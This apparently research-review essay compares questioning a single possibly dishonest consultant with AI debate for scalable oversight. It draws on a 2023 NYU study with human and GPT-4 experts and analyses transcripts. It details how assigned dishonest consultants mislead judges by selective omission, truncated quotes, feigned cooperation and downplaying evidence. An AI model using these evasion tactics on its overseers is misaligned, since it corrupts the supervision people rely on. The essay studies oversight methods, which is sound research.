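# Questioning a Single Advocate as a Substitute for an Opposing Debater

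## What a consultancy is and what questions are meant to do

Consultancy is a procedure for getting a correct answer with the help of an expert who may not be telling the truth. One person or AI system, the judge, has to choose between answers to a question but lacks the knowledge to do it alone. Another, the consultant, has that knowledge and argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. The judge listens, usually asks questions, and then decides. Nobody argues for the other answer, whereas in a debate two equally informed experts argue for opposing answers in front of the judge.

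Both procedures belong to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people in charge of them. Most current methods for shaping such systems depend on human feedback, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, warn that errors become harder to detect as tasks become too difficult for people to evaluate. A supervisor who can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true will reward both. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe "unreliable experts", which have access to the truth but may not report it accurately.

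Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, betting that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that an expert who faces an equally able opponent does best by being truthful. Michael and colleagues, working mostly at New York University, wanted to know how much the opponent contributes, so they needed a version without one, called consultancy. In their version, the judge and the consultant take turns writing, and the judge decides when to stop. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a single debater, so the judge gets the same amount of text per round as in a debate.

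### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

The researchers assign the consultant either the correct answer (an honest consultant) or the incorrect one (a dishonest consultant), with equal probability. If consultants were always right, a judge could score perfectly by agreeing with everything, and the experiment wouldn't test whether judges can catch a falsehood. The even split also makes consultancy comparable to debate, where one side is right and the other wrong by design, because the judge starts from 50/50 in both.

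Another reason to use consultancy is that it imitates the worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters can't recognise a false answer, the training teaches the model to sound truthful. Such a model might come to present false answers as true, as a dishonest consultant does, but without being told to.

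The even split has drawn objections. A real system may be right far more than half the time, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a large comparison with AI models in every role, concedes that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. Consultancy can also be artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

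One alternative is open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports that the judge found such consultants equally convincing whether they had chosen correctly or not. The judge's accuracy then mostly reflects how often the consultant is right, rather than the judge's ability to detect a wrong answer. The forced split seems better for testing whether questions expose a dishonest expert because it guarantees enough dishonest experts to question, although it does not predict how often a real adviser would mislead.

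### The hidden passage

An experiment of this kind needs questions that the researchers can grade but the judge can't answer. Michael and colleagues took theirs from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and used only its science fiction stories, which average about 27,700 characters. Bowman says in the 2023 slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that reading takes tens of minutes and that skimming or searching for keywords won't produce the answers.

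The questions come from the hard part of the QuALITY dataset. Most annotators given 45 seconds with the story got them wrong, and every annotator given unlimited time got them right. The researchers also dropped questions that readers could answer from a sentence or two of context. Each QuALITY question has four answers, and the researchers kept the correct one and the wrong one that annotators had marked as most tempting.

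The experts can read the whole story, while the judge sees only what they quote from it. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge is little help. In 91% of the debates in the 2023 study, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of task with AI models as the experts, and gave some human judges only the question and the two answers. Those judges were still right 60% of the time, so the wording of the answers must hint at which one is correct.

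This setup, the hidden-passage task, makes the judge depend on the experts. When judges already have relevant knowledge, they can ignore the arguments and answer from memory, so a good score is little evidence of how well the procedure works. The drawback is that the task covers only a narrow kind of expertise, in which the expert has read something the judge hasn't but need not reason any better.

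Verified quotes, which are excerpts that the system certifies as verbatim, keep an expert from inventing a different story. Khan and colleagues use a program that strips punctuation and capitals from each quotation, looks for an exact match in the text, and labels the quotation verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotes. When the researchers removed the quotes and left only arguments, an AI judge became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, but it did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together.

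A verified quote shows that certain words occur in the story, but not whether the next page contradicts them. In the 2023 study, the quotes in one round could cover at most about 1.8% of an average story. A dishonest consultant therefore has ample opportunity for selective omission, which means presenting true evidence for one's own side while withholding the evidence that would defeat it.

### How to score a judge

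Judge accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues compute it as an average of two figures:

judge accuracy = ½ × (accuracy with honest consultants) + ½ × (accuracy with dishonest consultants)

If a judge is right in 90% of cases with an honest consultant and 50% of cases with a dishonest one, the judge's accuracy is the average of the two rates, 70%. Calculating the rates separately keeps a judge from scoring higher just because they happened to get mostly honest consultants.

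A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% with honest consultants and 0% with dishonest ones, for an average of 50%, and a judge who believes none of them also averages 50%. Questioning therefore helps only if it lowers the judge's trust in dishonest consultants more than in honest ones. If it lowers trust in both equally, moving the judge above from 90% and 50% to 75% and 65%, the judge catches more lies but rejects more truths and still scores 70%.

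### Why questions might be enough

There is a good case that a judge who can ask questions doesn't need an opposing debater. The judge can refuse to credit any claim without a verified quote, ask for the surrounding lines if a quote looks clipped, and ask the same question in different words to compare the answers. A dishonest consultant has to fit a false reading of the story to real sentences from it, and each new answer is another chance to make a mistake. The judge can also ask about their own doubts, while an opponent has to guess what those are and may spend the whole debate on something the judge never found puzzling.

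Questioning also avoids the need for a second expert to act as opponent. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a person who consults an AI model typically has one model's answer to review. Michael and colleagues let the judge interrupt and ask questions partly because this made consultancy a stronger and more realistic rival to debate, and in some of their consultancies careful questioning brought out the right evidence.

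The argument has a more formal version in computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier, who checks selected details and needs no second prover. Zhang and colleagues adapt the idea to a person questioning an AI model. Their example is a conference organiser checking whether a schedule has conflicts. The schedule must meet J requirements about speakers and rooms. If the organiser picks one at random and checks it against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a level the organiser chose, whatever strategy the model follows.

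The proof requires every check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. Requests for clarification can guide later checks, but they don't count as evidence in this scheme. A judge who asks a consultant whether the story contains anything in favour of the other answer doesn't know how likely that question is to expose a false claim. A dishonest consultant can say no, and the judge has no records to check the answer against.

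### What an opponent adds

An opposing debater has read the story and does better when the judge stops believing the other side. The opponent therefore has the knowledge and the motive to quote a passage that the other expert left out, even if the judge doesn't know it exists. When the opponent wants to refute a claim but can't, the claim becomes more credible, and a lone consultant's claims never get that kind of support.

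Michael and colleagues print a pair of transcripts that shows the difference, but they chose it for that purpose, so it proves nothing about the average case. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy farce *The Cool War*, sold small arms to the Cubans. He wanted scapegoats for his own plans, but the tempting wrong answer is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. Pashkov does tell the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States, and the dishonest expert relied on this line in both transcripts.

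In the debate, the honest debater answered with a later scene in which Pashkov steals an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge put 99% on the correct answer. In the consultancy, the judge asked outright for the evidence on the other side. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans were arrested with the arms but never quoted the scene with the car. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that evidence might still be hidden. The judge was right about that, but had no way of knowing which of several thousand words to ask for.

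### Three comparisons

Whether questioning "works" can mean three different things, and it is easy to take a result about one for a result about another.

The 2023 study compared a questioned consultant with a debate and found that judges were 74% accurate with the consultant and 84% accurate with the debate. The gap measures how far a questioned consultant falls short of a debate, but not how much the questions helped judges. Without the questions, judges might have been only 60% accurate, or they might still have reached 74%.

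A researcher can instead vary who asks the questions. In Khan and colleagues' interactive consultancies, the human judge who made the decision also asked the questions. In their static consultancies, an AI model asked the questions and the human judge only read the finished transcript. A difference in results between the two would show that it matters who asks. If there is no difference, questions may still be valuable, because both kinds of consultancy include them.

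To learn what questioning itself adds, one has to compare a questioned consultant with an unquestioned one. Ideally the consultants, the stories and the amount of text stay the same, and the only change is that in one group nobody asks anything. With that figure in hand, the share of debate's lead that questioning recovers is:

share recovered = (questioned consultancy − unquestioned consultancy) ÷ (debate − unquestioned consultancy)

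Each term in the ratio is the judges' accuracy in one setting. If judges reach 70% with an unquestioned consultant, 75% with a questioned one and 85% in debate, questioning recovers 5 of the 15 points, or a third. A share of 1 would mean that judges are as accurate with questioning as with an opposing debater, and a negative share would mean that questions made judges less accurate. The ratio has the same form as the "performance gap recovered" that Khan and colleagues report, where the floor is the accuracy of a judge without any expert and the ceiling is the accuracy of a judge who has the text.

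When debate leads consultancy by only two or three points, sampling error can give almost any value for the share of that lead that questioning recovers. The share also depends on which debates are used for comparison. In the 2023 study, judges could question the debaters, so its debates combined an opponent with questions.

The larger difficulty is that neither study had human judges decide after hearing a consultant whom nobody had questioned, so the formula has no value for its floor. The closest evidence comes from a side experiment in which Khan and colleagues ran consultancies with AI judges for up to six rounds. Accuracy rose with the number of rounds. Honest and dishonest consultants both became less persuasive, and Khan and colleagues suspect that the repeated questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. But every extra round also brought more argument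 and more chances to quote the story, so the gain can't be attributed to the questions alone.

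## The 2023 New York University study: human judges question human consultants

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, who took turns as experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. Six belonged to the research team, and the last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. People judged every session. They also played the experts in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, while OpenAI's GPT-4 played the experts in the other 87 debates and 76 consultancies.

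At the start of a session, the judge read the question and stated how probable each answer seemed. In a consultancy, the consultant could then write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of verified quotes. Both limits were twice those of a single debater. The judge replied with questions or requests, gave new probabilities, and decided whether to go on. When the judge stopped, the latest probabilities became the final decision and everyone saw the correct answer, so judges could learn from their mistakes. Nobody judged two questions about the same story.

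The consultant sees the judge's probabilities after every turn. The researchers wanted experts to know what the judge was thinking, but the probabilities also show a dishonest consultant which quotes persuade the judge.

### How the judge's score works

Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they decided, and competed on a leaderboard for the best average score:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

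The scoring rule rewards judges for reporting what they really believe. If a judge continues twice and finishes at 80% for the correct answer, the score is log₂(0.8) − 0.10, or about −0.42. If the judge finishes at 80% for the wrong answer, the correct answer has only 20%, and the score is log₂(0.2) − 0.10, or about −2.42. A judge who is right in 80% of such cases averages −0.82. If the same judge had reported 95% each time, the average would drop to −1.02, because each wrong answer would score −4.42.

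All scores are zero or lower. A judge who says 50% and leaves immediately gets log₂(0.5) = −1, so a session is worth the judge's time only if it raises the score above −1.

The penalty for continuing is meant to stop judges from having the consultant quote the entire story. At 500 characters a round, quoting an average story would take about 55 rounds, and the judge would lose nearly 2.8 points. Michael and colleagues set the penalty low enough that a judge who is 90% sure gains from another round if it adds just two percentage points of confidence. The study therefore tests how much questions help a judge with limited time, and one who could continue indefinitely might do better.

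### Accuracy, length and confidence

| Experts | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds | Characters quoted per round | Bits per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

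When the experts were human, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. If the two procedures were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues put the realistic ceiling on accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer marked as correct.

Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. If half of the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest ones. Judges who could ask questions were therefore about twice as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was true as when it was false. A dishonest consultant could not have gotten even odds by staying silent, because the judge knew which answer the consultant had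 to defend and would have taken silence as an admission that it was false.

Consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds, compared with 2.7 for debates. The researchers describe debates as 68% as long, which matches the ratio of rounds. The difference in characters is smaller. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average characters per round gives about 3,600 characters of expert text for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy. Consultants also revealed more of the story, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5% in debates.

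The bits column measures how much the judge learned. A judge who goes from 50% to complete certainty in the correct answer gains one bit, and one who moves towards the wrong answer loses bits. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round in debates, or about a quarter of a bit over a whole debate, and 0.01 bits per round in consultancies.

The judges were right 74% of the time but learned almost nothing by this measure, partly because they were too confident when they were wrong. A judge who is right in 74% of cases and always reports 74% confidence would average −0.83 before any penalty for length. A judge with the same record who always reports 92% confidence would average −1.04, slightly worse than reporting 50% every time.

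Something like this probably happened in the human consultancies. Michael and colleagues attribute the average score of −1.24, which is worse than a coin flip, to the penalty for continuing. But that penalty lowers a judge's score by at most 0.20 over four rounds, so the average without it would still be no better than −1.04. The questions and answers led to more correct decisions, but confident mistakes cancelled out the benefit to the score.

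Judges were also better calibrated in human debate than in human consultancy. The researchers grouped final judgments by confidence, in steps of ten percentage points, and compared the confidence in each group with how often its judges were right. The average mismatch was 0.17 in consultancy and 0.11 in debate. Across the probabilities from all turns, judges who were less than 90% sure tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both. A supervisor who plans to act only on confident judgments would find this more worrying than the ten-point gap in accuracy, because they would be using the judge's confidence to decide which judgments to trust.

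### More quotes, less information

Judges learned less from consultants than from debaters, even though consultants gave them more new evidence per round (402 characters) than the two debaters did together (362). Consultants also wrote less around that evidence, so quotes made up about 40% of their text, compared with 27% of the debaters'.

Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to quote so much because judges don't believe their other claims. Without an opponent to test those claims, the judge can trust only the quotes, which the consultant chose. Judges said consultancies felt considerably harder to judge than debates because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something relevant.

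The researchers did not test this hypothesis. The count may also be high because participants learned in feedback sessions that judges should press consultants for plenty of evidence, which would produce more quotes whatever the consultant preferred to do. Either way, the amount of text a judge extracts is a poor guide to whether the questioning is working.

### The mistaken consultancies

The researchers read every human session in which the judge chose wrongly and tagged each with one or more causes. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The next most common cause, at 24%, was that a dishonest consultant had misled the judge by appealing to a false intuition. In 20%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from an honest consultant.

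These percentages come from few sessions. An accuracy of 74% over 96 consultancies means 25 mistakes, and 52% of those is 13. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The tags also depend on the opinion of researchers who had designed the study and knew which procedure they were reading about.

If about 48 of the consultants were dishonest and 40% of them succeeded, judges accepted a false answer about 19 times. Missing evidence would then have played a part in 13 of those deceptions, or roughly two thirds. Khan and colleagues later found that the same failure was the most common one in their own consultancies.

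That leaves about six sessions in which the judge rejected an honest consultant. In five sessions (20% of the mistaken consultancies), the researchers judged that an honest consultant had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. So an honest consultant can lose by arguing badly, and a suspicious judge may take the poor argument as a sign of dishonesty.

Michael and colleagues expect hidden evidence to become a bigger problem as questions draw on more material and experts get better at concealing it. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but the study didn't vary story length, and its only evidence about expert skill comes from comparing people with GPT-4.

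### GPT-4 as the consultant

GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers in 2023. Judges who questioned it as a consultant were 80% accurate overall, with 87% accuracy when it was dishonest and 74% when it was honest. Judges who questioned human consultants were more accurate when the consultant was honest.

The likely explanation is that the model's dishonesty was easy to detect. When a judge caught it in a clumsy lie, or got it to produce a good argument for the other answer, the judge had a strong reason to reject the answer it was defending. When GPT-4 was honest, the judge had no comparable reason to accept its answer and stayed in doubt. The model was also poor at finding evidence. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human experts, and 26% of what it quoted in consultancies repeated earlier quotes, compared with 2% for people. Michael and colleagues note that its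 training to be helpful and honest may have made it bad at lying, and that they may not have worked hard enough on its instructions.

This is the study's best result for questioning, and it depends on a consultant who can't keep a false story consistent. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, an account of a later experiment with debates about computer code, says its researchers used consultancy partly to check whether their experiments were valid. They were most concerned with cases where an AI system knows much more than the judge and can exploit the difference. By that standard, the GPT-4 sessions are a weak test, because GPT-4 rarely deceived the judges and so left little for an opponent to prevent.

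Experiments with later models have given different results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after an AI consultancy.

Michael and colleagues also compare GPT-4 with the human experts to see what happens as experts improve. With human experts instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy is higher in debate (84% versus 78%) but lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). If this pattern is real, questioning a lone expert becomes less reliable as experts improve, which is also when supervision becomes more necessary. But neither difference is statistically significant, and GPT-4 differed from the human experts in more than arguing skill. For example, it tended to repeat quotes.

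### How solid is the ten-point gap?

The size of the gap is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the number of sessions and the two accuracy rates, runs from about zero to 21 points, so debate may have a large advantage over a questioned consultant or hardly any.

Differences between judges may also have skewed the comparison. The researchers began collecting debates in February but didn't develop consultancy until June, and the group of participants changed with people's availability. Some judges therefore contributed much more to one procedure than to the other. If the better judges did more debates, debate would look better than it is.

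To check for this, Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows judges to differ in overall skill and in which settings they do better at. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0487, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. In the model, the odds of a correct decision in consultancy are about half those in debate. For a typical judge, this means roughly 86% accuracy in debates and 75% in consultancies, close to the raw figures.

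The correction matters because individual judges had a lot of influence. The two best judges, who both co-wrote the study, were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and they account for a good part of debate's 84% accuracy. The other judges must have been right in about 79% of their debates. The model handles this problem better than dropping the best judges from the debates and comparing the remainder with all of the consultancies, which would be unfair.

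The model doesn't adjust for which experts argued, or for practice. When regular feedback sessions began, participants already had plenty of experience with human debates but were still getting used to consultancy. Their questions might have improved with more time, in which case 74% understates how well questioning can work. But anyone who had taken part since February had months of general experience with the task by June, which should have helped in consultancies too. Inexperience with consultancy seems more likely to matter, because questioning a consultant is a different task from judging a debate, but the data can't separate the two effects.

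The forum user habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]* shared the study on the AI Alignment Forum, where a commenter was unimpressed. Only one pair of the four settings had a reported significant difference in accuracy, at p = 0.04, and it was unclear whether the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons. Michael replied that they had not, but that they had been interested in comparing human debate with human consultancy from the start. He added that the sample was small because each human debate took about two hours of people's time. His answer addresses the suspicion that the researchers went looking for a significant result, but the confidence interval is still just as wide.

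A bigger problem for judging the value of questions is that the study had no consultancies without them for comparison. The researchers tried debates without judge interaction in their pilots, but gave them up because judges had basic confusions that nobody cleared up, debaters couldn't tell whether they had answered a point, and the debates often ended too early. This is informal evidence that a judge's questions help, but it comes from debates, where an opposing debater also helps the judge.

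An earlier study from the same group, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), found no benefit from showing judges the experts' arguments. Michael and colleagues list the lack of questions from judges as one possible reason, but other differences could also explain the result. The earlier debates stopped after one round of rebuttal, and judges had 90 seconds with the story itself, so they may have learned more from skimming it than from the arguments.

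The 2023 study had no unquestioned consultant for comparison. The group's next study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), kept consultancy as a baseline and removed the judge's questions, but it also replaced the human experts and judges with trained AI models. The difference in accuracy between the two studies would therefore combine the effect of questions with the effects of those other changes.

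The 2024 study added a variant called double consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer but neither consultant replies to the other. Comparing it with debate isolates the value of refutation. In the 2023 study, debate gave the judge both a case for the other answer and an expert who attacked the first one, so it is unclear which of these accounts for more of the ten-point difference between debate and consultancy.

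In an October 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) still took the result as evidence that debate is worth using for hard tasks once models argue well enough, while acknowledging that the experiment covered only one domain.

### Would better judges close the gap?

If consultancy did badly because the judges were careless, training them might make it work as well as debate. But the authors who joined the forum discussion thought training would help debate more than consultancy.

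One author said that many of the mistakes in debates looked easy to fix with more careful judges, and guessed that debate accuracy could reach at least 90%. The list of errors partly supports this. Judges stopped after a single round in 25% of the mistaken debates and 8% of the mistaken consultancies, which a rule requiring one more round would fix. They missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the mistaken debates, compared with 20% of the mistaken consultancies. But bad questions limit accuracy to about 92.5%, so a score of 90% would leave almost no other mistakes. Bowman, another author, was less hopeful, writing in his 2023 slides that after many months of intensive effort there might not be much "low-hanging fruit" left for improving accuracy on these stories.

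Michael thought that some of the consultancy mistakes were of the same careless kind, but many would be harder to train away because the judge had to outmanoeuvre the consultant. A judge can learn to read more carefully and to wait another round, but it is harder to learn to ask for a passage one doesn't know exists, especially when the consultant has good reason not to reveal it.

He still considered consultancy a fairly strong rival to debate. A skilled and persistent judge can keep asking about the evidence until satisfied, and he described winning as a dishonest consultant as "far from trivial". He thought the result was best understood as a trade-off between accuracy and effort, since a judge may reach the right answer by questioning a consultant but has to work longer for it. The average of four rounds fits that description, but the calibration results fit it less well, because many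 judges stopped asking while they were confident and wrong.

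## What judges asked, and how consultants answered

Judges in the 2023 study learned to question consultants largely from their own mistakes. In regular feedback sessions, participants reviewed debates and consultancies that had gone wrong, and Michael and colleagues list the resulting advice for judges and consultants. Because the same people played both roles, a dishonest consultant often knew what the judge was trying to do.

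These tactics are participants' advice, and nobody tested one against another. Apart from common sense, the main evidence for how they perform is the published transcripts. The researchers chose some of these because they were interesting and drew five more at random from each setting. All five random consultancies with human experts happen to have an honest consultant, and the judges got all five right. They still show how honest consultants answer.

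### Asking for more of the story

The advice to press for plenty of evidence makes sense because the more a dishonest consultant has to quote, the more likely they are to reveal something that hurts their case. But the consultant still chooses the quotes, so a judge who only asks for "more" will mostly see parts of the story that the consultant thought were safe.

Participants found it helpful to ask for the text around a quote. A consultant can cut a passage off just before it turns against them, and the surrounding words show whether this has happened. A dishonest consultant can respond by extending the quote only in the direction that doesn't hurt their case, adding just a few words, or saying they have reached the quote limit, which is often true. Even then, the judge can tell when text has been skipped between quotes, because each quote carries numbers that give its position in the story,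 counted roughly in words and punctuation marks. If one quote ends at 852 and the next starts at 860, the consultant has left out the text in between.

The judge can also use the same numbers to request a particular stretch of text. Participants advised choosing parts that seemed likely to be interesting, or picking at random from parts the consultant hadn't covered, and then asking the consultant to explain them. Having to explain a passage might force a dishonest consultant into a contradiction. The consultant can't respond that no such evidence exists, because the judge has asked for a specific passage and will see if the consultant fails to supply it.

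The weakness is that the judge must guess where to look, and a random request will usually return something irrelevant and use up another round. Another suggestion was to ask for two long quotes, one from the beginning of the story and one from the end. That has the same weakness, unless the question is about how the story begins or ends.

### Asking about the other answer

Participants warned that asking the consultant what evidence supports the other answer might not work, though it seems a natural question. Their advice to dishonest consultants shows why: the consultant can simply say there is none.

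Honest consultants say this too. In a session on *The Desert and the Stars*, the judge had to decide whether the highest position a woman holds in the story is servant or farmer, and asked whether a farmer appears at all. The consultant replied that farming comes up only in passing and never in connection with women. The judge accepted this with 98% confidence, but noted that the consultant might have left out key evidence. The answer was correct, but a dishonest consultant could have given the same reply.

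A dishonest consultant takes some risk by flatly denying that there is evidence for the other answer. Judges know that the other option is supposed to be tempting, and may wonder why anyone would offer it if nothing in the story supports it. Participants therefore suggested that the consultant might do better to appear compliant, by giving the judge a real quote that supports the other answer and then explaining it away.

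Honest consultants can lose a judge's confidence by being open. In a session on *The Soul Eaters*, the consultant volunteered that parts of the wrong answer were true. The judge's confidence in the correct answer later fell from 67% to 41%, and the consultant conceded that trying to be fair may have been confusing. The judge still chose the correct answer.

Judges can also ask for evidence against the other answer. This makes it harder to reply "it's not in the story", since a consultant with nothing to say against the other answer looks weak. A dishonest consultant has to argue against the correct answer, and may have to misrepresent a passage to do it.

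Asking for evidence can be unfair when the correct answer is that something never happens. In a consultancy on *Out of the Iron Womb!*, GPT-4 correctly argued that the reader never finds out why the murderer is after the hero. The judge asked for evidence that the murderer was not a business rival. A consultant can't quote a sentence to show that something is absent, so GPT-4 could only reply that no rivalry appears in the story. The judge chose the wrong answer with 99% confidence, partly because the consultant had never disproved it.

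In a more demanding tactic, the judge assembles the best account supporting the other answer and asks the consultant to refute it. Participants thought that this makes any consultant, honest or not, search harder for contrary evidence, which gives a liar more chances to make a mistake. A dishonest consultant can respond by attacking a minor error in the account or arguing about the wording of the question. If the account's central claim survives, the judge knows that someone who has read the story and wants to refute the claim hasn't managed to.

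This is probably the closest a judge can get to replacing an opposing debater. But the judge has to build the rival account from passages the consultant supplied, and may never see enough of the story to think of the right account.

Participants also told judges not to believe consultants just because they engage with their questions. The advice to honest and dishonest consultants alike was to be as cooperative as possible, answer even unimportant questions and hide any frustration. If all consultants follow this advice, judges can't tell from a helpful manner whether a consultant is honest.

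### "The Cool War" with and without an opponent

The full transcripts of the two human sessions on *The Cool War* show what the consultancy judge missed. The correct answer is that Pashkov sold the Cubans arms to use them as scapegoats, not to make trouble for the Americans.

In the debate, the honest debater opened with important evidence, quoting a report of the Cubans' arrest with a cache of small arms and their complaint that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. The judge overlooked the mention of arms and leaned 70% towards the wrong answer. The honest debater objected and quoted another passage, in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat. The judge moved to 60% for the correct answer and asked how the framing worked. The honest debater replied by quoting the scene with the invoice and the stolen car, and a later report of what it led to.

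The judge's questions also helped. The judge twice asked the dishonest debater for the full conversation between Pashkov and the Cubans, and the debater finally quoted a part in which the invoice ends up in Pashkov's pocket. That quote confirmed the theft, and the honest debater had shown what the theft was for. The judge decided for the honest side, noting that the dishonest debater had not contested any of the later evidence.

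The consultancy judge saw several pieces of the same plot. In the third turn, the dishonest consultant pasted most of the arms deal, including the pocketed invoice, largely as unverified text. The fourth turn included an order to keep the Cubans in town. Neither detail means much to someone who doesn't know about the stolen car.

When the judge asked for evidence for the other answer, the consultant agreed and mentioned the arrest, but added that anyone arguing for that answer would have to "spin" it and that it would be a tough sell. The consultant appeared to comply by giving real evidence, but also told the judge to give it little weight. The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer.

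The consultant's verified quote about the arrest broke off mid-sentence because the quote limit had run out. Going by the position numbers in the two transcripts, the complaint about the fat little Russian ends only about 45 words and punctuation marks later, and the report of the invoice in the stolen car follows almost immediately. Both passages would probably have fitted into a single 500-character quote. The judge could not have known this, but a routine request to continue the quote could have revealed the decisive evidence.

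The judge asked for a fuller summary of the plot, but the consultant's summary left out the stolen invoice and the arrest. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, and neither passage was about the Cubans.

The remaining questions may have made matters worse. The judge wanted to know Pashkov's real intentions, preferably from his own words or thoughts. The consultant repeated Pashkov's remark about disturbances from the first turn. Pashkov makes this remark to the people he is about to frame, so it is poor evidence of his motives. By asking for a stated motive, the judge invited the consultant to repeat a misleading one. When the consultant did so, the judge apologised for having doubted it.

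The judge never asked the consultant about the rival account, for example whether Pashkov had helped cause the Cubans' arrest. The consultant could have denied it, but that would have been a lie about a specific event, which is riskier than leaving the event out.

Different people judged the two sessions, so some of the difference in the result may be due to the judges.

### How a judge recovered seven missing words

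In one of the transcripts that Michael and colleagues picked, a judge questioned a dishonest consultant until the truth came out, an outcome they describe as atypical. In the story, *Muck Man*, doctors turn people into "changelings" by altering their bodies to suit other planets. The question is what the main benefit of becoming a changeling seems to be. The correct answer is efficient labour and reduced prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue for superhuman powers.

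The consultant's opening speech quoted a fragment saying that the "advantages of changeling bodies" were greater. The judge asked for the rest of the passage and asked how anyone could tell that it wasn't about efficient labour. The consultant admitted that the hero becomes a changeling partly to shorten his sentence, but called this a secondary benefit. When the judge asked again for the surrounding text, the consultant gave only the words before the fragment. In the same turn, the consultant gave examples of superhuman powers, such as gliding between trees. The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer.

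The judge then asked what led up to one of these examples. It came from a conversation between the hero and a doctor handling his "case", so the judge asked whether anyone besides prisoners became a changeling. The consultant answered that becoming one was always voluntary and hinted that other people did it to improve their looks. After five turns, the judge was 75% sure of the wrong answer and, if the session had ended there, would have been deceived as other judges were.

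The judge asked the consultant to fill in most of the gap between two earlier quotes. The new text described a law under which convicts can earn their freedom by working as changelings, with one year of work replacing five years of their sentence. The judge then listed the remaining gaps by number and ranked them by importance. For the first gap, the consultant quoted the words at either end but skipped seven in the middle. When the judge insisted on the complete text, the consultant supplied the missing words, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling".

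With those words restored, the passage made sense. Companies needed workers on other planets, high pay attracted few of them, and the law supplied convicts instead. The judge now put 90% on the correct answer. Before deciding, the judge explained this interpretation to the consultant and asked whether it missed anything. The consultant fell back on the hero's personal motives and on what counts as a "primary" benefit. The judge found nothing new in the reply and ended the session.

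The questioning worked mainly because the decisive words were right next to a quote that the consultant had relied on from the start. It was enough for the judge to know that the consultant kept failing to provide those words, even without knowing what they were. The position numbers showed that the consultant had skipped seven words in the middle of a passage the judge had asked for, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that. The judge later mentioned the "dodginess around the quotes" as a reason for not believing the consultant.

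The judge was also unusually persistent. The consultant took nine turns, so the judge lost about 0.4 points in penalties and finished with a score of roughly −0.55. The judge of the *Cool War* debate needed only three rounds and scored about −0.11.

Some circumstances helped the judge, who began with a slight preference for the correct answer and heard about the reduced sentence in the consultant's first turn. A more careful liar would have avoided quoting anything close to the damaging passage. In *The Cool War*, the consultant's favourite line is almost 4,000 words and punctuation marks away from the report about the stolen car. Expanding that line would never have revealed the report, and the judge could discover the truth only because the consultant chose to mention the arrest.

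### Tricks that worked on GPT-4

Participants had separate advice for questioning GPT-4. They suggested asking for a summary of the whole story, because the model sometimes revealed the correct answer when it was supposed to be arguing for the wrong one. Asking about the other answer worked better than it did with people, since the model's replies often showed that it was defending the wrong answer. Judges could also look for arguments with few quotes, or with quotes that had little to do with the claims around them.

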